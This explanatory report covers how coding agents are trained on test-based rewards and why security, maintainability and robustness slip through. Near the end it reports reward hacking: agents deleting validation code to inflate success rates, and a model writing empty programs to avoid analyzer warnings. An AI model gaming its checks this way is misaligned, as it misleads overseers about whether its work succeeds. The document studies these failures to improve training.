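# Non-functional requirements in the training objectives of coding agents

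## What are non-functional requirements, and how are coding agents trained?

A functional requirement specifies what a program must do, such as which output it should give for a particular input. A non-functional requirement specifies how well the program must do it, or what qualities the program must have, such as being secure, fast, easy to read or easy to change. Software engineers have used the two terms since the 1980s. Coding agents are language models that complete programming tasks by reading a repository (a software project's files and their change history), running commands and editing files. Companies train these agents largely by running tests on the code they produce and rewarding the code that passes. These tests mostly check functional requirements.

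In a hypothetical example, a company's web application stores each customer's invoices as text files in that customer's own folder. The application already has code that lays out such a file as a printable page. Customers now want to download an invoice by its file name. The functional requirements are that the name of an existing invoice returns that invoice in the usual page layout, and that a name that matches nothing returns a "not found" message. The company also wants things that no customer would think to request. Nobody should be able to use the download to fetch files other than their own invoices. A developer who later changes the page layout should have to change it in only one place. If the disk fails, the people who run the application should find out.

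### Where these properties sit in the standard quality model

The usual reference for such properties is the international standard ISO/IEC 25010. Its second edition, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), divides software product quality into nine characteristics. One of them, functional suitability, concerns whether the product provides the functions its users need. The other eight are security, maintainability, reliability, safety, flexibility, compatibility, performance efficiency and interaction capability (how well people can operate the product through its interface). Non-functional requirements concern these eight or the narrower properties into which the standard subdivides them. Engineers call such a property a quality attribute.

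Security and maintainability are two of the attributes that matter most for agents' code. The Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), defines security as a product's capability to give people and other products only the access to data that they are authorized to have, and to defend against attacks. It defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify the product, and divides it into modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability.

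Readability has no entry of its own, but it belongs under maintainability, mainly through analysability, which is how easily someone can judge the effect of a planned change, trace the cause of a failure or find the part that needs editing. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving the quality of generated code, also places readability under maintainability, together with naming, structure and documentation.

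Robustness, meaning how acceptably a program behaves under invalid input, failures or load, has no entry in the standard either, and it is harder to classify. The closest entry is fault tolerance, the part of reliability that the standard defines as operating as intended despite hardware or software faults. Behavior under heavy load is closer to capacity, a part of performance efficiency, and some protection against bad input falls under interaction capability. Kadam left reliability out of the review, reasoning that tasks confined to one function or repository rarely allow anyone to measure it.

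In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, maintainability is the only one of the nine characteristics that does not significantly influence the people who use the product for its main purpose. It affects the people who maintain the system. For example, a customer who downloads an invoice cannot tell whether the code behind the button is short and tidy or long and tangled.

Researchers dispute the word "non-functional" because they have never agreed on what it covers, and because the same requirement can be functional or non-functional depending on how it is worded. Glinz found this lack of agreement in *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007) after comparing definitions from standards, textbooks and the web. A requirement that a system prevent unauthorized access to customer data counts as non-functional, but it counts as functional when written as a rule that the database admits only users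 with an authorized user name and password. Glinz also tried a classification without the term but found that too radical, since people who write requirements need some way to separate these concerns from the functional ones.

### From a pull request to a training task

Training an agent takes a large supply of programming tasks, each with an automatic way to judge the result. Public repositories provide both. On GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request, a patch (a set of changes to the code) submitted for review. Many pull requests link to an issue, a short text that reports a bug or requests a feature. Many also contain tests, which are small programs that run the new code and check whether it does what it should.

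*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba turned such pull requests into tasks. The team started with about 33.3 million pull requests made between 2021 and 2025. It removed those that touched too many files or lines or had no recognizable tests, and prioritized those with a linked issue. About one million remained.

Suppose the invoice download entered its project through one of these pull requests, with three tests, one for each functional requirement. A language model first splits the merged change into a "fix patch", which holds the changes to the program, whether they repair a bug or add a feature, and a "test patch", which holds the changes to the tests. The pipeline then restores the repository to its state before the change, so the download no longer exists. The text of the issue becomes the agent's instruction. Later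 commits (recorded changes) could reveal the answer, so the Qwen Team (2026) also deletes everything after the pull request from the project's history, as *The Verification Horizon* explains. The team also cuts off network access where the task does not need it.

The next step is to build the verifier, which checks the agent's work. A separate building agent assembles an isolated copy of the software environment and writes a script that runs the tests and reports success or failure. The script usually runs the tests from the pull request, but if those can't easily be launched, the building agent may write a new test. The script must also be checked. *MEnvAgent* (2026) describes a two-phase check for a similar pipeline, in which the tests must fail with only the test patch applied, confirming that the problem exists, and then pass once the fix patch is added.

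Chen and colleagues found that this check alone let through scripts that only searched the source files for the text of the expected fix. They therefore added a detector that rejects any script that does not execute the code. This is sensible because a file can contain the expected text and still not work. The detector also means that the verifier judges a patch by what happens when the program runs, not by how the code is written.

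Reviewers accepted the original developer's patch, perhaps after asking for clearer names or a missing security check, but the pipeline uses it only to confirm that the tests can pass. Nothing compares the agent's patch with the original afterwards. The pipeline produced 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories, about a quarter of them in Python.

The agent then attempts the task by reading files, running commands, editing code and perhaps writing its own tests, and stops when it judges the work done. *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports that an attempt takes tens to hundreds of such steps. At the end, the system copies the task's tests into the agent's environment and runs them. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

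The tests normally come in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the change and should pass after it, so they check whether the agent did what the issue asked. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the change and must still pass after it, so they catch damage to the rest of the program. The grading instructions in *SWE-World* (2026) set the reward to 0 if any test in either group fails.

Some teams replace the all-or-nothing reward with partial credit. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) set the reward to the fraction of target checks that pass, or to zero if existing behavior breaks. The reward still comes from checks on the finished work, so a patch that passes them all earns the maximum however it is written.

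### Learning from a 0 or a 1

A model that begins this kind of training can already write code. It has learned to predict text from very large collections that include source code, and usually to imitate worked examples as well. In the eight-stage *Rufus-Air* recipe, the first stage is imitation of about nine million examples, and the sixth is practice on repository and terminal tasks. Developers can also use tests to choose the examples a model imitates. Chen and colleagues recorded agents at work and kept only the 500,000 attempts whose final code passed the verifier and an in-house quality filter.

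In reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, the model is not shown a correct answer. Its choices are partly random, so two attempts at the same task can produce different patches. The training system obtains a reward for each attempt and adjusts the model's parameters so that choices made in high-reward attempts become more likely and those made in low-reward attempts less likely. Over thousands of tasks, behaviors that tend to lead to passing tests become more common.

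An attempt may contain a hundred commands and several edited files, but its reward is a single digit, which carries very little information about that much work. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup, in which the credit computed from that digit applies equally to all the text the model wrote during the attempt. If an attempt includes both a careful check on a file name and a pointless copy of an old function, training reinforces or discourages both equally.

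A raw 1 is also hard to interpret, because a success on an easy task, where almost every attempt gets a 1, teaches the model much less than a success on a hard task. The training therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the model usually does on the task. Some methods train a second model, called a critic, to estimate this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method that needs less computation, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same task as the baseline. Training then makes attempts that score above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely. Dong and colleagues, who work on the models of the Chinese company Xiaomi, use groups of sixteen.

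The model therefore learns from a group only if its attempts score differently. When every attempt passes or every attempt fails, each score equals the average and the reward provides no training signal. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that this happens even when the agent debugged much better in some attempts than in others. Chang and colleagues discarded such groups and drew more attempts to replace them. Before training, they also removed tasks that the model solved reliably or never solved, which left about 4,000 tasks.

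*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than fifty papers from 2018 to 2025. Besides rewards based on tests, the researchers found rewards for resembling a reference solution and rewards from models trained on human preferences. For repairing issues in real repositories, however, they call test execution the most faithful reward and recommend other signals only as additions to it.

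The *Rufus-Air* recipe ends with a stage in which a learned model scores answers for their general quality. This stage trains on conversational prompts, so it can't be relied on to make an agent's code readable or secure. The Amazon team judged agent tasks unsuitable for it because the scoring model could not reliably check whether an answer met complex constraints.

### Two patches for the invoice download

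Suppose now that an agent attempts the invoice task several times, and that two of the attempts end in the following patches.

Patch A contains a copy of the page-layout code, pasted from elsewhere in the project. It takes the file name from the request, appends it to the path of the customer's folder and opens whatever is there. If anything goes wrong, it discards the error and returns "not found".

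Patch B calls the helper function that the rest of the site uses to lay out invoices. It checks that the requested name refers to a file inside the customer's own folder before opening it. It returns "not found" only when the invoice does not exist. For any other failure, it shows the customer a message that the download did not work and records the cause in the application's log.

Both patches pass the same three tests. The existing invoice comes back, its layout is right, and the made-up name produces "not found".

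The differences appear later and affect different people. When the company redesigns its invoices, a developer who updates the shared helper will find that Patch A's downloads still have the old design, which is a maintainability problem. Patch A's missing check creates a well-known security hole called path traversal. In a file path, `../` means "one folder up", so a customer who requests a name that begins with it can get outside the folder and read another customer's invoices or the server's settings. The discarded errors make the patch less robust. If the disk fails, every customer will be told that their invoices do not exist, and the log will have no record of the failure.

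The verifier returns 1 for both Patch A and Patch B. If other attempts in the group failed, both patches score above the group's average by the same amount, so training gives the choices behind each patch equal credit and makes them more likely.

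## What is still wrong with agents' code that passes its tests?

How much patches like Patch A matter depends on how often agents write them. To find out, researchers have shown agents' patches to maintainers, had agents build on earlier code, attacked agents' code with exploits, and followed projects and companies that adopted AI tools. Much of the evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced. Newer scores cover some quality attributes and show more progress on some than on others.

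### Patches that maintainers would reject

In a study published in March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked open-source maintainers whether they would accept agents' patches. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks made from GitHub issues. The benchmark grades a patch much as a training task does, by running fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. To check whether the tests reject good patches, METR added 31 that had failed, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of the 27 issues involved.

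To account for how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 of the original human-written patches for these issues, without telling them who had written each patch. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR also tried counting every patch that the maintainer judged at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, and the result hardly changed.

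The maintainer chose a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not properly fix the issue. Only code quality is clearly non-functional. The other reasons are functional faults that the tests missed, so only part of the 24 points is due to the omitted quality attributes.

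The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely changed, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Since the gap varies this much between models of similar ability, it is unlikely to be a fixed limit of the technology.

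In METR's study, the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request. They also ignored missing tests, which favored the agents. The tasks were small, with human patches that changed about 17 lines on average. METR saw some sign that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best of their time.

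The study's age matters more. By September 2026, the leading system passed 97% of SWE-bench Verified, according to Kadam. Nobody has repeated METR's review with models of that generation, so the share of their patches that a maintainer would accept is unknown.

### Code that agents keep extending

A 17-line patch leaves little room for bad design. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) leaves more by having agents write a program from scratch and then extend it several times as new requirements arrive. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add, in order, support for JavaScript and C++, search by code structure, automatic fixes, and support for three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have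 to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint.

Each checkpoint starts in a new session, so the agent knows its earlier work only from the code it left behind. It never sees the tests, which check the program's outputs and don't constrain its internal design.

Orlanski and colleagues measured the code in two ways. *Structural erosion* is the degree to which a program's complexity has piled up in a few overgrown functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, a standard count of the independent paths through a function, which is roughly one more than the number of decisions in it. Each function gets a "mass":

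mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function with 25 lines and a complexity of 16, and ten functions with 4 lines and a complexity of 2 each. The large function has a mass of 16 × √25 = 80. The small ones have a mass of 2 × √4 = 4 each, or 40 together. The program's erosion is 80/120, or about 0.67.

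*Verbosity* is the share of lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines in the program. The page-layout code pasted into Patch A from elsewhere would count as duplicated.

Across 15 models, up to GPT 5.5 from spring 2026, erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240. The agent had written a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options instead of one helper function for all of them.

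Agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, against 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 human-written Python repositories. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars scored about the same as famous frameworks, so the difference isn't just that the human sample contains the best-kept code. Erosion also rises over time in human projects, but less often (in 53% of their histories).

The researchers calculate that agents' code erodes five times as fast per step as human code, but that number is hard to interpret because the steps differ. An agent's step is a new set of requirements, while a human project's step is the interval between two commits that the researchers sampled at random from its history, which may contain one small change or many. The difference in levels of erosion is better evidence, though it compares programs written in a few sessions with projects that many people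 have worked on for years. Most of the agents' code also did not pass all its tests. GPT 5.5 passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model completed a whole problem.

Orlanski and colleagues then tested whether agents write better code when asked to. They gave three OpenAI models a prompt that either listed wasteful and over-engineered patterns to avoid or required a written plan before any code. With the list, GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, so the model could evidently write tidier code than it did by default.

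With the prompts, however, the share of checkpoints at which every test passed fell by an average of 2.4 points for the list and 3.6 points for the plan, and each checkpoint cost about 12% more. Code started out cleaner but then deteriorated at about the same rate as without the prompts, except that GPT 5.4's code improved from start to finish with the list.

Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, has scores for models from the second half of 2026. The table lists them beside the original paper's scores.

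| Code | Checkpoints with every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human repositories (average of 473) | not applicable | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.5 with a list of patterns to avoid | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
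| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than the average human repository, so padding and duplication may be nearly solved for the strongest models. Erosion is still far from solved, as Astra's is well above the human average and rises to 0.70 when the model runs at medium effort. The share of checkpoints passed has hardly changed since GPT 5.5.

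### Does agents' code make the next change harder?

Erosion and verbosity are proxies for maintainability. A 240-line function is a maintainability problem only if it makes later changes slower or riskier. Two studies from 2026 tested this directly by giving an agent the same task twice, once on top of human-written code and once on top of agent-written code.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a test called CodeThread from existing benchmarks. They deleted the bodies of certain functions in a repository and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests of the original functionality and had not accidentally fixed the benchmark's issue. The same agent then tried to resolve that issue, starting from either its own version or the developers'.

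The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, and each worked on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the agent resolved fewer issues when it started from its own code. The largest drop was 13.1 points, from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks involve longer edits across several files. The average drop was about 8 points for refactoring tasks, which reorganize code, and about 4 points for bug fixes.

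Each attempt ran only once, and the comparison on one benchmark uses 16 tasks, so the individual figures are noisy. The overall direction is better supported. In 454 cases, only one of the two starting points led to success, and 64% of those successes started from the human code.

The data do not support messy code as the explanation. Patel and colleagues compared the human and agent versions of the inherited code on four standard metrics: cyclomatic complexity, a similar measure that penalizes nesting, and two measures of size. None of the differences on these metrics helped predict which version would lead to success. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its input or handles errors. Where it had, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.83 times as high. Even with this factor, the statistical model explained only a small part of the variation.

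Pan, Zhang and colleagues used newer models and longer sequences in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026). Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories. Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, worked through these with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They made the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier code and once on top of their own. The agents never saw the tests used to grade them.

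Agents' success rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they worked on their own code. If success also requires all tests from earlier changes to still pass, the drop is 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because at the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

Pan and colleagues then separated the cases by whether the code an agent inherited from itself already failed tests from an earlier change. It did in 68% of them. In these cases, agents ended with every test passing only 1.9% of the time, against 23.7% when they did the same tasks on the developers' code. They also solved the new task itself less often, by 7.6 percentage points. One agent, for example, had split a text into lines in a way that lost the line endings. At the next change, it read its own faulty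 code, reused the method and failed again.

In the other cases, the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, and the disadvantage disappeared. After the researchers removed tasks that earlier work had already solved, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1). Most of the next agent's trouble therefore came from unrepaired functional faults.

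The two results conflict, since Patel and colleagues also started from agent code that passed the existing tests and still found that it made later work harder. Differences between the tasks may explain this. In CodeThread, the agent rewrites functions and then works on an issue in the same area of the code, often in a large professional project. In SWE-Maintain, the median repository has 1,744 lines, the median developer patch changes 17, and more than a quarter of the later tasks are unrelated to the earlier ones. Bad design has less chance to cause problems under those conditions. Code that passed every earlier test also tended to come from easier sequences. The models differ too, and newer ones may write code that is easier to build on.

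Neither study supports the claim that messy code, as the usual metrics measure it, is why agents fail at later changes. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the earlier change, including its size, its complexity and how many other parts of the program it affected, and none predicted when an agent's own code would hinder it. In the prompting experiment in *SlopCodeBench*, GPT 5.5's erosion fell by more than half, yet the model passed fewer checkpoints. The prompt may have distracted the model from the task, but if erosion had been the main obstacle, reducing it should still have helped somewhat.

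One sequence in SWE-Maintain is a clear example of code that passed its tests but was hard to build on. The task was to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which had dropped some names that the library used. The developer defined replacements once for the whole file, while the agent edited only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and for the next one. Later code relied on the shared definitions, so 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. The comparison is a little unfair, because the project's developers wrote that later code with their own version in mind. But a maintainable change has to allow for code that nobody has written yet, and the tests at the time could not check for that.

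Both studies also measure maintainability only for agents. People read code differently and tire more easily, and a function that a model can take in at once may take a person an afternoon to understand. There is less evidence on human maintainers, and not all of it is negative. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment that found no loss of maintainability when developers took over code that others had written with AI help.

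### Security

Researchers who test the security of generated code usually count a solution as secure only if it also works. Otherwise, an invoice download that returns "not found" for every request would pass any test for leaking other customers' invoices, despite being useless.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) did this for the server side of web applications. It combined 28 scenarios with 14 software frameworks to make 392 tasks. Each generated program went through functional tests and then real attacks that security experts designed for each scenario, including path traversal, the vulnerability in Patch A. The models date from early 2025 or before and wrote the code without an agent's tools. Even the best model produced a wrong or insecure program 62% of the time, and on average about half of the programs that worked were open to attack. The *BaxBench* website also reports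 that security requirements make the coding harder and reduce correctness.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved the test to agents in real repositories. Its benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks, each based on a security hole that a developer introduced and later fixed. For each task, the researchers took the repository as it was before the fix, removed the vulnerable feature and asked an agent to write it again. The request describes what the feature should do without mentioning security. The functional tests come from the old version of the project, and the security tests from the fix. To validate the tests, the researchers checked that the developer's vulnerable version passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, and that the fixed version passes both.

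The best combination in the study, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) with the SWE-agent framework, produced working code on 57% of the tasks. Its code was both working and secure on only 11.8%, so roughly four out of five working solutions had a vulnerability. The results show that agents often make the same kinds of mistake as human developers when nobody mentions the danger. They don't show that agents are worse than people, because the benchmark consists entirely of features that a human developer got wrong at first, which makes the human score for first attempts zero.

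Zhao and colleagues either had agents work out which kinds of security weakness a task was prone to or told them the right kind. Security improved, but most of the problem remained, and functional correctness fell by 7 points.

Endor Labs, a security company, has since run SusVibes on commercial agents. In March 2026, the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 produced working code on 84.9% of the tasks and code that was also secure on 11.2%. In the same series, SWE-agent with the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.3% and 7.8%. The newer model and tool scored nearly 30 points higher on function but only about 3 points higher on security. Even the security difference may not be a real improvement, because Zhao and colleagues had measured 11.8% for the same older model and framework.

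A joint score needs the functional score beside it. Cursor with Gemini 3 Pro produced code that both worked and was secure on only 5.6% of the tasks, half of Opus 4.6's figure. But its code worked on just 27.9% of tasks, so it produced working but insecure code on about 22%, compared with about 74% for Opus 4.6. People deploy code that works, so a model with a higher joint score can still lead to more vulnerable code in use.

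Later models have done better, but security still lags far behind function. According to a summary of the leaderboard by Uvik, a software firm, the best joint score is 29.0%, by Cursor with Claude Fable 5, and the median over 24 combinations of tool and model is 14.8%, compared with 72.9% for function alone. In Kadam's runs of current models, published in October 2026, frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks.

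### Robustness

Robustness has been studied much less. The studies here do not put agents' code under heavy load or simulate a failing disk. *SlopCodeBench* comes closest to testing robustness directly. Each of its problems includes tests of how the program behaves when something goes wrong, and Orlanski and colleagues report these separately from the tests of normal behavior. The pass rate on these error tests fell from 80.1% at the start of a problem to 62.2% at the end.

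The pass rate on other hidden tests, which check normal behavior in more depth, fell much less, from 62.7% to 57.7%. This is consistent with the idea that error handling is one of the things that get worse as an agent keeps adding to a program. However, the pass rate for the core features spelled out in the instructions fell the most, from 64.6% to 35.5%, and later checkpoints may be harder. The benchmark has no human score for comparison. The result shows only that these agents, from late 2025 and early 2026, handled failures worse at the end of a problem than at the beginning.

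In CodeThread, agents rewriting functions sometimes added a check that rejected input with an error. Other times they returned an empty value where the developer's version would have raised an error. Patel and colleagues call this a silent fallback, and Patch A similarly reports a disk failure as "not found". All of these changes passed the existing tests.

Patel and colleagues used a language model to trace these differences in cases where the agent later failed on its own code. The altered behavior remained unchanged in 85.9% of the cases, and the judge model linked it directly to the failing test in 20.6%. A second judge model produced a similar overall association, which makes the finding less dependent on a single judge model.

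It is unclear whether the agents' versions were less robust. An extra input check can improve a function considered on its own. The developers also wrote the follow-up tests for their own code and its particular errors, so some of the failures may only show that the agent's version was different. But if other code in the program relies on an error appearing, returning an empty value instead moves the problem somewhere harder to trace.

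### Projects and companies that use AI tools

Benchmarks leave out much of what protects real projects, such as code review, security scans and people who know the system. They also leave out the pressure to ship. *SlopCodeBench* and SusVibes can show what code agents write on their own, but not how much of that code ends up in products.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compares open-source GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not, before and after adoption. The adopters added 1.84 times as many lines of code as would have been expected without Cursor. Kadam quotes the study as finding that this gain in speed was temporary, while increases in code complexity and in warnings from static analyzers (tools that inspect code without running it) persisted.

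The warnings increased because the projects grew. Once the researchers controlled for the size of the code, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. But complexity was still 9% higher than in comparable projects, which suggests that the code had changed in structure as well as size.

Both also slowed later development. By the study's estimates, complexity would have to roughly triple, or warnings increase about fivefold, to cancel the gain in speed. The 9% is small by comparison, although complexity also rises as a project grows. The study came out in November 2025, so it reflects tools and models from that year or earlier.

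A study by He and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the Cursor study, found a more favorable result at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. That period includes the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though the records do not show which model a developer used. By the end, the firm labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, and output per engineer was close to double its old level.

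The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, and neither did fixes after merging. Both should have risen if AI had been adding many faulty patches to the code base. This is the strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading of the benchmarks, because it comes from years of real work that was reviewed. The researchers warn that the company was unusually favorable to AI, with unlimited access to the tools, and that developers chose when to start using them.

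A revert also records only a fault that somebody noticed and thought serious enough to undo the change. If Patch A went live in this company, nobody would have a reason to revert it until a redesign or an attack exposed its faults. He et al. found that the gain in output was mostly in newer repositories and barely present in old ones, so faults in much of the code had had little time to show.

They did find that code review suffered. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviews were increasingly approvals without a comment. Review is where a person would catch a missing path check or a pasted function that the tests miss.

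AI may not be the only reason reviews became lighter. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents began to contribute. Their testing habits improved slightly. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in repositories with no agent activity.

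## Why do rewards based on tests leave these properties out?

Rewards based on tests omit most quality attributes because of where the tests come from, what other verifiers cost, when bad code causes harm, and which scores companies publish. The influence of published scores is the hardest of these causes to prove. Few experiments have tested whether the omission makes a model's code worse during training or only fails to improve it.

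### What a training task loses from the pull request

Code reviewers mostly ask for things that tests don't check. *Modern code reviews in open-source projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) classified over 1,400 changes that developers in two projects made because of a review. About 75% of the changes concerned maintainability and 25% concerned function, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). *Does Order Matter?* (2026) likewise reports that 75% of the defects reviewers find hinder future development without breaking anything now. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bird and Bacchelli) also found that reviews at Microsoft were less about defects than developers and managers expected. These studies count changes and comments without weighing their importance, and preventing one crash may matter more than improving ten variable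 names.

A training task keeps almost none of this, because the pipeline drops the discussion between the contributor and the reviewers. *The Verification Horizon* notes that the real intent behind a task may depend on offline discussions, project conventions or what the maintainers expect. The Qwen Team uses a model to filter out tasks whose tests don't match the instruction, but this can't restore information missing from both. In the invoice example, the issue asks for a download and the tests check for one, so they match, even though neither includes a reviewer's objection to the pasted page-layout code.

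The rules for building tasks also exclude some of the most relevant changes. A pipeline normally requires each task to have at least one fail-to-pass test. A pure refactoring reorganizes code without altering its behavior, so there is usually nothing for such a test to detect. Pan and colleagues excluded refactorings from their benchmark for this kind of reason, along with formatting-only changes. A training pipeline with the same rule loses the commits that only made the code easier to maintain.

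Developers who generate synthetic tasks can choose a different mix of task types. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small coding agent on tasks that a language model wrote. In the first batch, 85.2% of the tasks were bug fixes and none were refactorings. By the fifth batch, 17.0% were refactorings and 12.4% were performance improvements. Tests still verified every task.

Tests often miss even the behavior that somebody asked for, so it isn't surprising that they miss unstated requirements too. Of the 300 changes in Pan and colleagues' benchmark, 108 came from commits that changed no tests or whose new tests did not distinguish a correct solution from the old code. In Kim and colleagues' tasks, on average only 28% to 38% of the requirements in a task description matched at least one grading test, depending on the batch.

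Some tests constrain how code is written without making it better. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 35.5% of which had tests that enforced specific implementation details. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the task description. A cleaner patch that gave the function a different name would fail.

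### Why tests win over other verifiers

*The Verification Horizon* judges verifiers by three criteria. A verifier should be cheap enough to use at the scale of training, faithful to what people actually want, and resistant to gaming, so that its verdicts stay reliable while a model is learning to satisfy it. The Qwen Team argues that most existing verifiers meet only two of these:

| Verifier | Cheap at scale | Faithful to intent | Resistant to gaming |
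|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | No, they cover "only a thin layer of intent" | Relatively |
| A model acting as judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit it |
| Review by human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

These ratings are the team's judgments rather than measurements, but a rough calculation supports the rating for human review. Kim and colleagues trained their agent in five rounds of 200 updates, with 256 attempts per update, or about 256,000 attempts in total. Their model had four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on the patch from each attempt, the reviews would take more than 42,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work.

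Tests take little effort to use as a reward mainly because developers have already written them, so this advantage disappears where no tests exist. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) calls unit tests often infeasible as a reward for a large and varied set of prompts, because someone would have to write a thorough suite for each one. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), Ouyang, Qian and colleagues also found that running tests nearly doubled the training time of two models compared with rewards that are faster to compute.

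A static analyzer can take less compute to run than tests. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) presents a set of analyzers that scores a program for maintainability, security, reliability and performance in well under a second. Expense explains why no human reviews each patch during training, but not why so many recipes leave out analyzers.

A better explanation is that an analyzer's warnings are hard to turn into a trustworthy reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* that a model rewarded only for avoiding warnings learned to write empty programs, which contain no defects. A test's pass or fail is already a single number, but a developer who combines warnings with tests has to decide how much a readable function should count compared with a passing test.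 Masud and colleagues identify this as a general problem in rewards for software, where correctness, security, efficiency and readability compete and are hard to reduce to one number.

Tests are only relatively hard to game. In extended training runs for *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), agents removed validation code to inflate their success rate. Still, a failed test usually means something is wrong, and an agent can't change a test's result by being persuasive, as it might with a judge.

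### Harm that comes after the reward

The reward for an attempt is assigned as soon as the tests have run. Patch A's faults don't harm the company until a redesign or an attack. By then, the attempt may be months old and the model may already have a successor.

Vulnerabilities are the clearest example. The SusVibes benchmark has security tests only because someone eventually found each vulnerability. A training task made from the original pull request would have had only the functional tests, and the insecure code would have earned full reward by passing them.

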